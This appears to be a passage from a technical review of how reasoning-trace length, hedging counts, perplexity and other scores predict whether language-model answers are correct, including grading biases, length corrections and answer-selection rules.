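A long trace may contain a long argument or a short one with many repetitions. A score that measured only the repetitions might avoid penalizing necessary work. Researchers have tried to build such a score by mapping which steps depend on which others.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 identify the shortest sequence of steps in a trace that is enough to derive the correct answer. Their redundancy ratio is the share of steps outside that sequence. The 21 models averaged between 11 and 303 steps per answer, but the shortest sequences averaged 7 to 47.

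Low redundancy wasn't associated with high accuracy across models. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest ratio, 0.33, and an accuracy of 70%. The most accurate model, the Qwen3 model with 93 steps per answer, had a ratio of 0.69 and an accuracy of 87%. This comparison is weak evidence about how to choose between attempts by one model, and the ratio can't be used for that anyway, because finding the sequence requires knowing the correct answer.

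*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) presents a measure that doesn't require the correct answer. For each step, a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lists the earlier steps it follows from. A step is off-path if no chain of these links connects it to the final answer. In the pencil problem, checking that 28 + 8 = 36 is off-path if no later step uses the result.

Liu and colleagues then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities in each step depend on earlier steps, by comparing the probabilities with those steps visible and hidden. The inefficiency score is the share of this dependence, over the whole response, that off-path steps account for. Unlike length, the score can be high for a short response if an irrelevant step accounts for much of the dependence.

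The inefficiency score was a poor guide to correctness. Liu and colleagues report Cliff's delta, which you can convert to AUROC by adding 1 and halving the result. Treating high inefficiency as a sign of error gives AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60 across ten combinations of model and question set, including 0.51 for Qwen3-30B on MATH.

Those responses followed a fixed template of three to ten major steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-30B write freely and had DeepSeek V4 Pro mark the steps afterwards, the AUROC on MATH rose to 0.65. They describe this test as consistent with their main conclusions, but the change is substantial for this score. The template may have suppressed some of the repetition that the score is meant to detect.

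Liu and colleagues also deleted the off-path steps and had the models answer again from what was left. Accuracy changed by no more than half a point in eight of the ten combinations, and the largest drop was 3.3 points. The models therefore mostly didn't need the deleted steps to state the answer. Those steps could still have helped them work it out, for example by confirming a result that later steps used.

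None of this shows that redundancy is a better basis than length for choosing an attempt. Liu and colleagues generated one response per question, so their results don't separate differences in question difficulty from differences between attempts at the same question. Their responses on MATH were also only about 600 tokens long. A typical contest attempt in Hassid and colleagues' tests was more than 10,000 tokens long, which leaves much more room for redundancy.

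## Reasoning length as a confidence score across different questions

The fewest-steps rule compares attempts at one question. Length can also be used to rank answers to different questions, assuming that longer traces are more likely to end in a wrong answer. Someone with a thousand answers and time to check a hundred would check those with the longest traces. This can help even if length only reflects how hard the question is, and it doesn't require token probabilities or a change to the prompt.

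### Length compared with stated confidence

In work presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six started out as Qwen2.5 models, so the results show what reasoning training changed.

The questions came from ten datasets, with 1,000 taken from each. Eight were multiple choice and covered medicine, school science and general exam subjects, as well as Folktexts, in which the model must judge whether a person described in US census data earns more than a certain amount. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, require short answers in the model's own words.

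Three prompts asked for confidence in different ways: as one of ten phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a list of the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts:

| Model | Stated confidence | Length | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
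| iw-SFT-32B | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

For every reasoning model, length comes within 0.03 of stated confidence. For the two models without reasoning training, it is clearly worse.

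To add two quantities on different scales, Devic and colleagues rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose traces average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 800, and stated confidence averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10. A response with 1,200 tokens and a confidence of 80 scores 1 for its length and −0.5 for its confidence, or 0.5 in total. Rescaling requires a batch of responses but no answer key. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the sum beat both length alone and stated confidence alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so the two must contain partly different information.

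Reasoning length predicts correctness about as well when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, its average AUROC was 0.735 with a prompt for only an answer and 0.738 with a prompt for both an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Sequence probability did slightly better than length, though this result is quoted less often. It averaged 0.744 against 0.728 for OpenThinker2-32B and 0.711 against 0.693 for Skywork-OR1-32B, and it scored higher on all ten datasets for both models. Sequence probability also falls as a response gets longer, so it already includes much of the information in length. The main advantage of length is therefore convenience, since it can be measured without token probabilities.

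The main tests stopped generation at 4,096 tokens, which makes length look like a better signal than it is. An unfinished trace is among the longest and usually has no answer, so it counts as wrong. The effect is probably modest, since the comparison with sequence probability allowed 8,192 tokens and length still did nearly as well.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving out unfinished responses. It tested three newer models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Length had an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.673 for mean token entropy and 0.678 for a method that samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. The best score, which Braun and colleagues calculated from the models' internal activations, reached 0.711. A new method for reasoning models that needs more compute than counting tokens therefore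 has to predict correctness better than length does, and many methods are barely better.

### Question difficulty and training bias as explanations

Harder questions need more steps, but this seems to explain only part of the link between reasoning length and correctness. To test the explanation, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics collection with difficulty ratings assigned by a language model. Correct traces got steadily longer as the ratings rose. But among problems with the same rating, including the hardest, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

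Length therefore carries information beyond that rating. It could still just reflect difficulty, because two problems with the same rating may differ greatly in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. Only comparing repeated attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed. Hassid and colleagues did this and found that wrong attempts were usually longer in mathematics, but not on the hardest science questions.

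Another possible explanation is how GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training reasoning models, handles length. GRPO samples several responses to a question, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and divides the resulting credit or penalty by the number of tokens in the response. If a wrong response has a penalty of 1, each token gets a penalty of 0.001 in a 1,000-token response and 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Correct responses likewise get more credit per token when they are short. This alone could teach a model to write more when it is wrong.

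A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method for about 200 steps on competition mathematics, then tested it on the ten datasets. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the increase doesn't depend on that division.

However, a gain of 0.03 is much smaller than the gains in the main results. Most of the models in those results learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, which could have given them a length bias. Stated confidence also got worse in this experiment, from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and 0.569 with Dr. GRPO, whereas it improved in most of the other models. A short run of training on mathematics evidently doesn't reproduce all the changes seen in those models.

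### Strong results without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi disputes this, based on a comparison of eight models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B count as four of them, because each is tested with its reasoning mode on and off, so the same model can answer the same problem with and without a long trace. The other four are two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which Althoubi classes as non-reasoning.

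Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 responses in total. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500 and the sets from two school competitions, AIME and AMC, are open-ended mathematics, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens, and grading required an exact match so that leniency couldn't favor responses of a particular length.

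On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929, far above the averages Devic and colleagues reported. The reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the others 0.878. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative with reasoning on, and counted the prediction as failed.

The table's last column shows each model's pooled AUROC on the other four benchmarks, calculated by subtracting the drop Althoubi reports from the model's MATH-500 AUROC.

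| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

In the last column, all four reasoning models have higher values than all four others, although the smallest gap is only 0.009. Such small gaps are weak evidence, particularly because responses that hit the token limit or had no gradable answer affect some models more than others. Still, the equality of the two groups on MATH-500 doesn't seem to extend to the rest of the data.

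The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't directly test the claim about training, because switching off the reasoning mode changes what the model writes but doesn't undo its reasoning training. Only the Gemma results provide evidence about whether length can be informative without that training, and on MATH-500 it is.

### Whether answer format explains the disagreement

Althoubi proposes that both sets of results are right and that they differ because of answer format. Harder open-ended mathematics problems take more writing, so length varies a lot and tracks difficulty. On knowledge and multiple-choice questions, length supposedly varies too little to be informative. The AUROCs fit this description, ranging from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three mathematics benchmarks and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones.

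But the results of Devic and colleagues include large changes that format can't explain, because the format stayed the same. On MedQA, a multiple-choice set, length had an AUROC of 0.589 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.810 for iw-SFT-32B, which is the same model after reasoning training. On TriviaQA, which has no answer options, the AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.851 after the training that produced OpenThinker2-32B.

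Those figures come from the prompt that asks for a confidence phrase. With the prompt that asks for five guesses, the untrained model already reached 0.759 on TriviaQA. A list of guesses probably gets longer when several answers seem possible, so this prompt may have led the model to write more about questions it was unsure of. That supports part of Althoubi's argument, that length is informative when something makes it vary with difficulty. Reasoning training may have this effect, and so may the nature of a mathematics problem.

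Althoubi's own data don't show that multiple-choice traces are short, either. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 9,458 tokens on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond and 5,251 on the open-ended MATH-500. These averages don't show how much length varied within each benchmark. The study also can't separate the effects of format and subject, because all its open-ended problems are mathematics. Testing open-ended questions in law or history, or multiple-choice versions of the MATH-500 problems, would help separate the two.

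Lucky guesses lower the best possible AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but that explains only part of the gap. For Althoubi's models, this maximum ranges from 0.735 to 0.992 and is well above 0.8 for most.

### Very hard questions and unfamiliar benchmarks

Length is a poor confidence score on questions that a model mostly gets wrong. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that Devic and colleagues studied were right 39% to 46% of the time, and length had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. Stated confidence was no better, at 0.56 to 0.63. Both scores also tended to do worse on the hardest DeepMath problems. One plausible reason is that a model's traces are nearly all long when it finds nearly all the questions hard.

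Factors other than low accuracy can also make length a poor signal. On NonambigQA the models were right just over half the time, yet length scored 0.66 to 0.75. On Folktexts they were right more than 70% of the time, but length scored 0.56 to 0.72. Some errors on Folktexts are unavoidable because two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes, and nothing in the trace could reveal those errors.

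The AUROC of length also fell more than that of most scores when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks. It fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The AUROC of agreement between samples fell for seven models, while that of a score based on log-probability rose for six.

The loss can't come from a formula tuned to MATH-500, because counting tokens involves no fitting. Pooling different benchmarks probably contributes, because responses of the same length can have very different error rates on different benchmarks. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,000 tokens on both MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but got 4% of answers wrong on MATH-500 and 17% on MMLU-Pro.

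A token cut-off is therefore specific to the task, and also to the model. On GPQA-Diamond, Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 15,083 tokens and Qwen3-32B averaged 7,219, so a limit of 10,000 would flag a typical Olmo response but not a typical Qwen one. Ranking responses by length within a single model and task avoids both problems.

### Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait"

Devic and colleagues think length works as a confidence score largely because long traces contain more forking tokens. These tend to appear where the next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning the text could easily have continued differently. For Skywork-OR1-32B, the forking tokens include "perhaps", "maybe" and "wait", but also "yeah", "also" and "outline".

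To turn this into a score, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy in each dataset and counted how often those tokens appeared in each trace. The count had an average AUROC of 0.738 for OpenThinker2-32B, slightly above the 0.728 for length. Counting only the best of the 50 tokens for each dataset, most often "maybe", gave 0.724. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the correct answers to choose the token.

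As a confidence score, the count of words from a fixed list of six also did about as well as length. But one of the six was "or", and a long text contains more of almost any common word. In the two reasoning models examined, the median rank correlation between the number of forking tokens and length was well over 0.8. The counts could work because they measure hesitation, or merely because they measure length.

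Althoubi tried to separate hedging from length by removing the part of the hedge count that length predicts. The method ranks responses by length and by number of hedging expressions, fits a line that predicts the hedging rank from the length rank, and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted hedging rank. A response then scores high only if it hedges more than expected for its length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this adjustment lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, so nearly all of the count's predictive value had come from length.

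This adjustment can mislead when hedges are rare. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148. This is more likely because most responses had the same number of hedges, perhaps zero, than because hedging is a strong sign of a correct answer. The adjustment would rank those responses by length alone, in reverse order. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so reversing it would give 0.107, close to the reported 0.148. Hedges should be much more common in Qwen3-8B's long traces, so its result is more trustworthy.

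Braun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method and a list of more formal words, such as "ambiguous" and "dubious". They divided the responses into ten groups by length and calculated AUROC within each group. The number of distinct uncertainty words in a trace had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63 overall and 0.52 to 0.59 within the groups, so these words may carry a little information beyond length. The test is weaker evidence about everyday hedges such as "maybe", and only about a quarter to a third of Gemma 4's traces contained any of the listed words.

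### The ratio of hedging to checking

A long trace may contain many doubts because the model keeps raising them, or because it raises them and then checks its work. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, proposed a score that tries to tell these cases apart:

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checks + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases, such as "let me verify", scores 2. With six hedges and five checking phrases it scores 1, and a lower score means more confidence. Both counts grow with trace length, so dividing one by the other should cancel much of the effect of length.

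The lists of phrases differ between models. Pandey and colleagues start with words that several language models suggest, then add similar phrases from 90 of the tested model's traces. Building the lists doesn't require knowing the correct answers, although they chose the thresholds for each model by inspection.

They tested seven models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and other reasoning tasks, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Four of the models show their full traces. The other three, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, show only summaries. The average AUROCs were:

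| Score | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Length + stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Ratio + stated confidence | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

On full traces, the ratio does much better than length, which would be surprising if the ratio were only an indirect measure of length. Once stated confidence is added, the ratio's advantage over length shrinks to 0.014 across all the models and isn't statistically significant. On summaries, length plus stated confidence does slightly better.

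The ratio's lead over length on full traces comes entirely from two of the three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only science questions, the ratio and length both average 0.76. On BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes 27 kinds of task, length averages 0.59 and the ratio 0.73. Sorting a list of words and working out a date probably take different amounts of writing regardless of difficulty, and the ratio may help mainly by canceling such differences. Comparing traces of similar length would show how much the ratio adds beyond this, but Pandey and colleagues didn't do so.

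Traces with no hedges made up 25% of the 5,455 responses, and 96.1% of them were correct, compared with about 80% of all responses. The share of traces without hedges varied from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where only four of seven such traces were correct. Traces without hedges are also likely to be short, so the natural baseline is the accuracy of the shortest quarter of traces, which the paper doesn't report.

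One person then reviewed the 54 errors among these traces and attributed 46 of them to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But the review covered only answers marked wrong, so it could only raise the figure. The rule also depends on how a model words its reasoning, so an instruction to sound confident could remove the hedges from a trace without making its answer more likely to be right.

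## How length distorts probability scores and the tests of them

Length is a useful confidence score, but it also affects scores that aren't meant to measure it. A longer response makes the model look less confident by sequence probability, but often more confident by perplexity. Length can also affect how software marks answers right or wrong, which distorts the tests of the scores.

### Why sequence probability favors short responses

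Each extra token can only lower the sequence probability, which favors short responses. Suppose one response has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. Their sequence probabilities are 0.012 and 0.006, so the short response ranks higher even though each of its tokens had a lower probability.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) discusses how length distorts confidence scores in systems where a small model answers first and a larger model takes over when the small model's confidence is low. If the score is sequence probability, the system may keep a poor answer because it is short, or replace a good one because it is long. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens can over-correct, so that the system replaces short answers too often.

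On mathematics problems, favoring short responses can be an advantage, because they are more often right.

### Why averaging does not remove the effect

Perplexity averages over tokens, but length can still affect it because later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones. By then the solution method is set, and much of the text repeats earlier names and numbers.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 50 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.5, then spends 150 tokens restating the solution at an average of 0.05. The total negative log-probability rises from 25 to 32.5, so the sequence probability falls. The average drops from 0.5 to 0.16, so perplexity falls from 1.65 to 1.18. The response now looks less certain by sequence probability but more certain by perplexity, even though the restatement adds nothing to the argument.

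Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same split in real responses. After rescaling, they fitted a straight line to each score against response length. For Llama 3.1 8B on the school word problems in GSM8K, uncertainty measured by sequence probability rose with length (slope 0.42), while uncertainty measured by perplexity fell (slope −0.11). Token entropy behaved much like perplexity. Accuracy also fell with length (slope −0.28), so perplexity indicated more confidence in longer responses even though they were more often wrong.

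Kang and colleagues plotted several confidence scores against response length for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 64 responses to each question in LiveBench-Math, a recent mathematics benchmark. Longer responses had higher confidence by every measure except self-certainty, which hardly changed with length. The plots pool different questions, so they can't show how confidence would change if the model wrote more about the same question.

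Kang and colleagues also found that many responses with no usable answer had high confidence when measured by perplexity. Some of these repeated the same text over and over, which makes each new token very easy to predict. Such responses had low self-certainty. They concluded that a model couldn't raise its self-certainty just by writing longer but meaningless reasoning.

### Padding a trace while keeping the answer fixed

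Braun and colleagues tested this conclusion directly. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) and kept the answer the same. At every length, they checked that the model would still produce this answer under greedy decoding. The padding was irrelevant to the question, so a good confidence score should hardly have changed.

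Scores summed over tokens indicated more and more uncertainty, because each number in the counting text added a little. Average negative log-probability, token entropy and self-certainty, which are averaged over tokens, moved towards their values for the counting text alone. Counting is very predictable, so these averaged scores made the padded responses look more certain.

Meaningless text can therefore raise self-certainty, at least in this model. That doesn't contradict the plots by Kang and colleagues, which show one model's ordinary responses, because a score can show no trend with length in ordinary text and still change when padding is added.

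The direction of the change depends on the padding. Random words would probably have made the averaged scores look less certain. Real reasoning differs from both counting and random words, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much an extra thousand tokens of reasoning would change a score.

Two scores avoided most of the effect of length because each uses a single position. The probability of the first generated token stayed nearly constant. The score Braun and colleagues propose, which uses the model's internal activations at the marker that ends the reasoning, changed modestly at first and then leveled off.

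### Subtracting the effect of length

Vashurin and colleagues propose a simple correction. They fit a line that predicts a response's uncertainty from its length, then subtract the prediction:

adjusted uncertainty = uncertainty − (α × length + β)

α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. The residual measures how uncertain a response is compared with others of its length. Fitting the line requires a set of responses but no answer key.

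Suppose the fitted line predicts an uncertainty of 0.60 − 0.001 × length in tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Response A has 100 tokens and an uncertainty of 0.48, and response B has 400 tokens and an uncertainty of 0.30, so B ranks as more certain. The line predicts 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B, which leaves residuals of −0.02 and 0.10. Ranked by residual, A is more certain, because its uncertainty is slightly below the prediction for its length and B's is well above.

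This version suits tasks where length is unrelated to quality. Vashurin and colleagues use it for translation, where output length depends mostly on the length of the original. They describe translation quality as largely independent of length, although 45 of the 72 trends they list are statistically significant. The trends are small compared with those for sequence probability, but some are as large as those for perplexity.

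In mathematics, longer responses are wrong more often, so removing all dependence on length would throw away useful information. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts accuracy from length, and also subtract that prediction from the uncertainty. If predicted accuracy is 0.95 − 0.0005 × length, it is 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. The adjusted uncertainties become −0.92 and −0.65, which widens A's lead from 0.12 to 0.27. Fitting the second line requires graded answers, so the corrected score is no longer label-free.

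They tested the correction with the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how quickly average quality rises as one discards the most uncertain responses first. A random score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Gemma 2 9B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
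| Mean token entropy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The correction substantially improves perplexity and entropy, and reverses their trend with length. It hardly changes sequence probability, because that score already favored short responses, which is the right direction on GSM8K.

Some of the improvement in the corrected scores must come from adding length as a predictor of accuracy, not from removing a distortion. Comparing them with length alone, or with the residual alone, would show how much each part contributes.

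A straight line may also fit long reasoning traces badly. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in multi-step reasoning may rise and fall in phases. If reasoning has an optimal length, accuracy doesn't follow a straight line either. A line would then subtract too much at some lengths and too little at others. Vashurin and colleagues tried curved fits, but on translation, where the best curves were only slightly better than a line in most cases. GSM8K solutions are also far shorter than a reasoning model's traces on contest problems.

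### When the grader also depends on length

Many studies of factual questions grade responses automatically by counting the words they share with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its F1 version combines the fractions of the reference and of the response that this sequence covers.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference answer is "George Eliot". The response "Middlemarch was written by the English novelist George Eliot" contains the whole reference, but only two of its nine words match, so its F1 score is 0.36. The wrong answer "T. S. Eliot" scores 0.40, so any cut-off that accepts the correct response also accepts the wrong one.

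Santilli and colleagues show mathematically why such errors matter for AUROC. They start with a grader whose mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let a be the share of responses marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. As long as a + b is greater than 1, random grading errors move every score's AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the scores in the same order, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

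The formula no longer holds if the grader's mistakes and the confidence score both depend on length. For example, suppose there are two correct responses, with 4 and 21 words, and two wrong ones, with 5 and 20. Ranking the shortest first gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the grader marks the 21-word response wrong because it is long, the only response still marked correct is the shortest, and the measured AUROC rises to 1.

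Collecting more responses wouldn't fix this bias, because the same kind of error would recur. The bias makes scores that favor short responses look better than they are and scores that favor long ones look worse, so it can change which score appears best.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing seven graders on four sets of factual questions, using four models with about 7 billion parameters and eight scoring methods. Some graders counted shared words, some compared numerical representations of meaning, and others used a language model as a judge. The four models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

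Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the scoring methods. Length alone was competitive under the graders that counted words or compared representations, but came last under the model judges.

Four human annotators then checked each of 450 of the responses. The model judges agreed with the annotators most closely. The F1 version of ROUGE-L favored short responses, and its agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the cut-off. This is good evidence that length did well under the word-counting graders largely because of grading errors. All 450 responses came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

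*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar problem. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 when ROUGE-L graded the answers and 0.58 when GPT-4o-mini did. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and compares their meanings, fell only from 0.84 to 0.73, so perplexity was slightly ahead under ROUGE-L but well behind under GPT-4o-mini. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed on the same questions, and on another set it was higher with the model judge, so a correction that suits one model's results may not apply to another's.

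The two papers seem to disagree about how useful length is as a signal. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the mean and standard deviation of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy, whereas length ranked last under Santilli and colleagues' model judges. One possible reason is that a standard deviation requires several answers. Large differences in length between answers to the same question may be a sign that the model is uncertain, and a single answer's length can't show this.

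Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores, its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide. A model judge's bias toward certain vocabulary or writing styles could also overlap with what a score measures.

### Why mathematics largely escapes the grading problem

For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, software can extract the final number and compare it with the key, so the length of the reasoning does not affect whether the answer is marked correct. Most of the mathematics results on reasoning length, including Althoubi's, therefore avoid the bias that Santilli and colleagues describe.

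Counting unfinished traces as errors makes length look better as a confidence score. It can also make perplexity look worse, because a model stuck repeating itself produces text with very low perplexity. Studies should report how many responses had no usable answer and whether they counted those as errors.

The extraction step can fail on finished responses too. One of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options, because the software had extracted text from some responses that didn't match any option. After Althoubi excluded those responses, four distinct answers remained.

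### When to remove length and when to keep it

Comparing responses of similar length can test whether a score measures more than length. Braun and colleagues did this for each confidence score, using the same ten length groups as for uncertainty words. The table shows averages over three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
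| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Braun and colleagues' score | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights, measures how the token probabilities respond and adds up the results over the trace. It had the highest AUROC of the existing methods across all responses, but much of that apparent advantage came from length. Among responses of similar length, its AUROC was lower than that of mean token entropy, even though TokUR takes five passes through the model.

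Self-certainty lost more than mean token entropy did, so it seems to depend more on length in these models than in the plots by Kang and colleagues. On Gemma 4, it reached only 0.561 at similar lengths, compared with 0.661 for mean token entropy.

*UMAS* (2026), which proposes a confidence score for systems of several cooperating language models, reports a similar test with four length groups. The AUROC of length fell from 0.663 to 0.560, and the AUROC of every other score except perplexity also fell. Perplexity was probably the exception because length had not been raising its AUROC.

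Length still had some predictive value within the groups in both tests, because responses in the same group can differ in length. Using more groups reduces this but leaves fewer responses in each. The test isn't possible when almost all responses are the same length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), more than 99% of one model's responses on a long-answer benchmark stopped at the 256-token limit.

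A score can help find errors even if its AUROC is low among responses of similar length. Suppose 90 of 100 short responses and 50 of 100 long ones are correct, and a score shows only whether a response is short or long. Its AUROC is 0.74 overall and 0.5 within each group. Someone with time to check 100 responses would find 50 of the 60 errors by checking the long ones, compared with about 30 in a random sample. Removing the effect of length would make the score no better than random selection.

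A researcher who proposes a new score needs to know whether it improves on counting tokens. *UMAS* tests this by predicting correctness from length and sequence probability, first without its own score and then with it. Adding the score raised AUROC by 0.04 on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in 14 of 20 settings. When the researchers rebuilt the score from length-normalized probabilities, its AUROC fell, so some of the dependence on length was useful.

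When choosing between attempts at one question, subtracting a line fitted to many questions could correct too much or too little for length. The line's slope mixes differences in difficulty between questions with differences between attempts at the same question, and only the latter matter for the choice. The correction should therefore come from comparing attempts at the same question.

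## Choosing by confidence compared with majority voting

When a model attempts a question several times, the final answer can come from the attempt with the lowest perplexity, a majority vote, or a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each attempt.

These rules can pick three different answers. Here are six invented attempts at one question, each with a weight of 1 divided by its perplexity:

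| Answer | Perplexity of each attempt | Votes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 15 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

The lowest perplexity belongs to 18, the majority choose 12, and the weighted vote goes to 15.

The weighted vote overturns the majority here only because the perplexities are so far apart. For two attempts to outvote three, their average weight has to be more than 1.5 times that of the three. If all six perplexities were between 1.1 and 1.3, 12 would still win, with a total weight of at least 2.3 compared with at most 1.8 for 15.

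Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out. Choosing by confidence could help in these cases if at least one attempt is correct.

### Taking the most confident attempt

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) tested lowest-perplexity selection on nine sets of questions, with 40 attempts per question from Falcon-40B-Instruct. On all nine, the attempt with the lowest perplexity was right more often than a random one, by an average of 11 percentage points. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 40.5%. The gains ranged from 0.4 points on a set of commonsense questions to 29 points on joining the last letters of two words.

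Perplexity also did better on mathematics than three checks that required asking the model about each step's relevance, arithmetic or consistency with earlier steps. Used alone on GSM8K, the best of these checks reached 35.6%, compared with 41.5% for a version of the perplexity score.

A random attempt is a weak baseline, though, because majority voting can use all 40 attempts. The paper also cites the 2022 work that introduced majority voting for the finding that weighting votes by perplexity alone doesn't improve the result.

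Kang and colleagues compared selection with voting. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions about the output of computer programs, with 8 to 64 attempts per question. Taking the first attempt that contained an answer gave an average accuracy of 47.9%. Taking the attempt with the highest self-certainty gave 52.7%, and majority voting gave 56.1%.

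More attempts don't always help when a single answer is chosen by confidence. On LiveBench-Math, self-certainty was the only confidence measure tested that kept improving up to 64 attempts. The others, including perplexity, leveled off or got worse after 16. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar decline in a score based on internal activations. As the sample grows, correct answers accumulate votes while errors spread across different answers, but choosing the top score becomes more likely to select an outlier.

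Perplexity's outliers include repetitive responses that contain no answer. Kang and colleagues removed these before the LiveBench-Math comparison, so such responses can't explain perplexity's poor results there. Perplexity would probably have done even worse if they had been kept.

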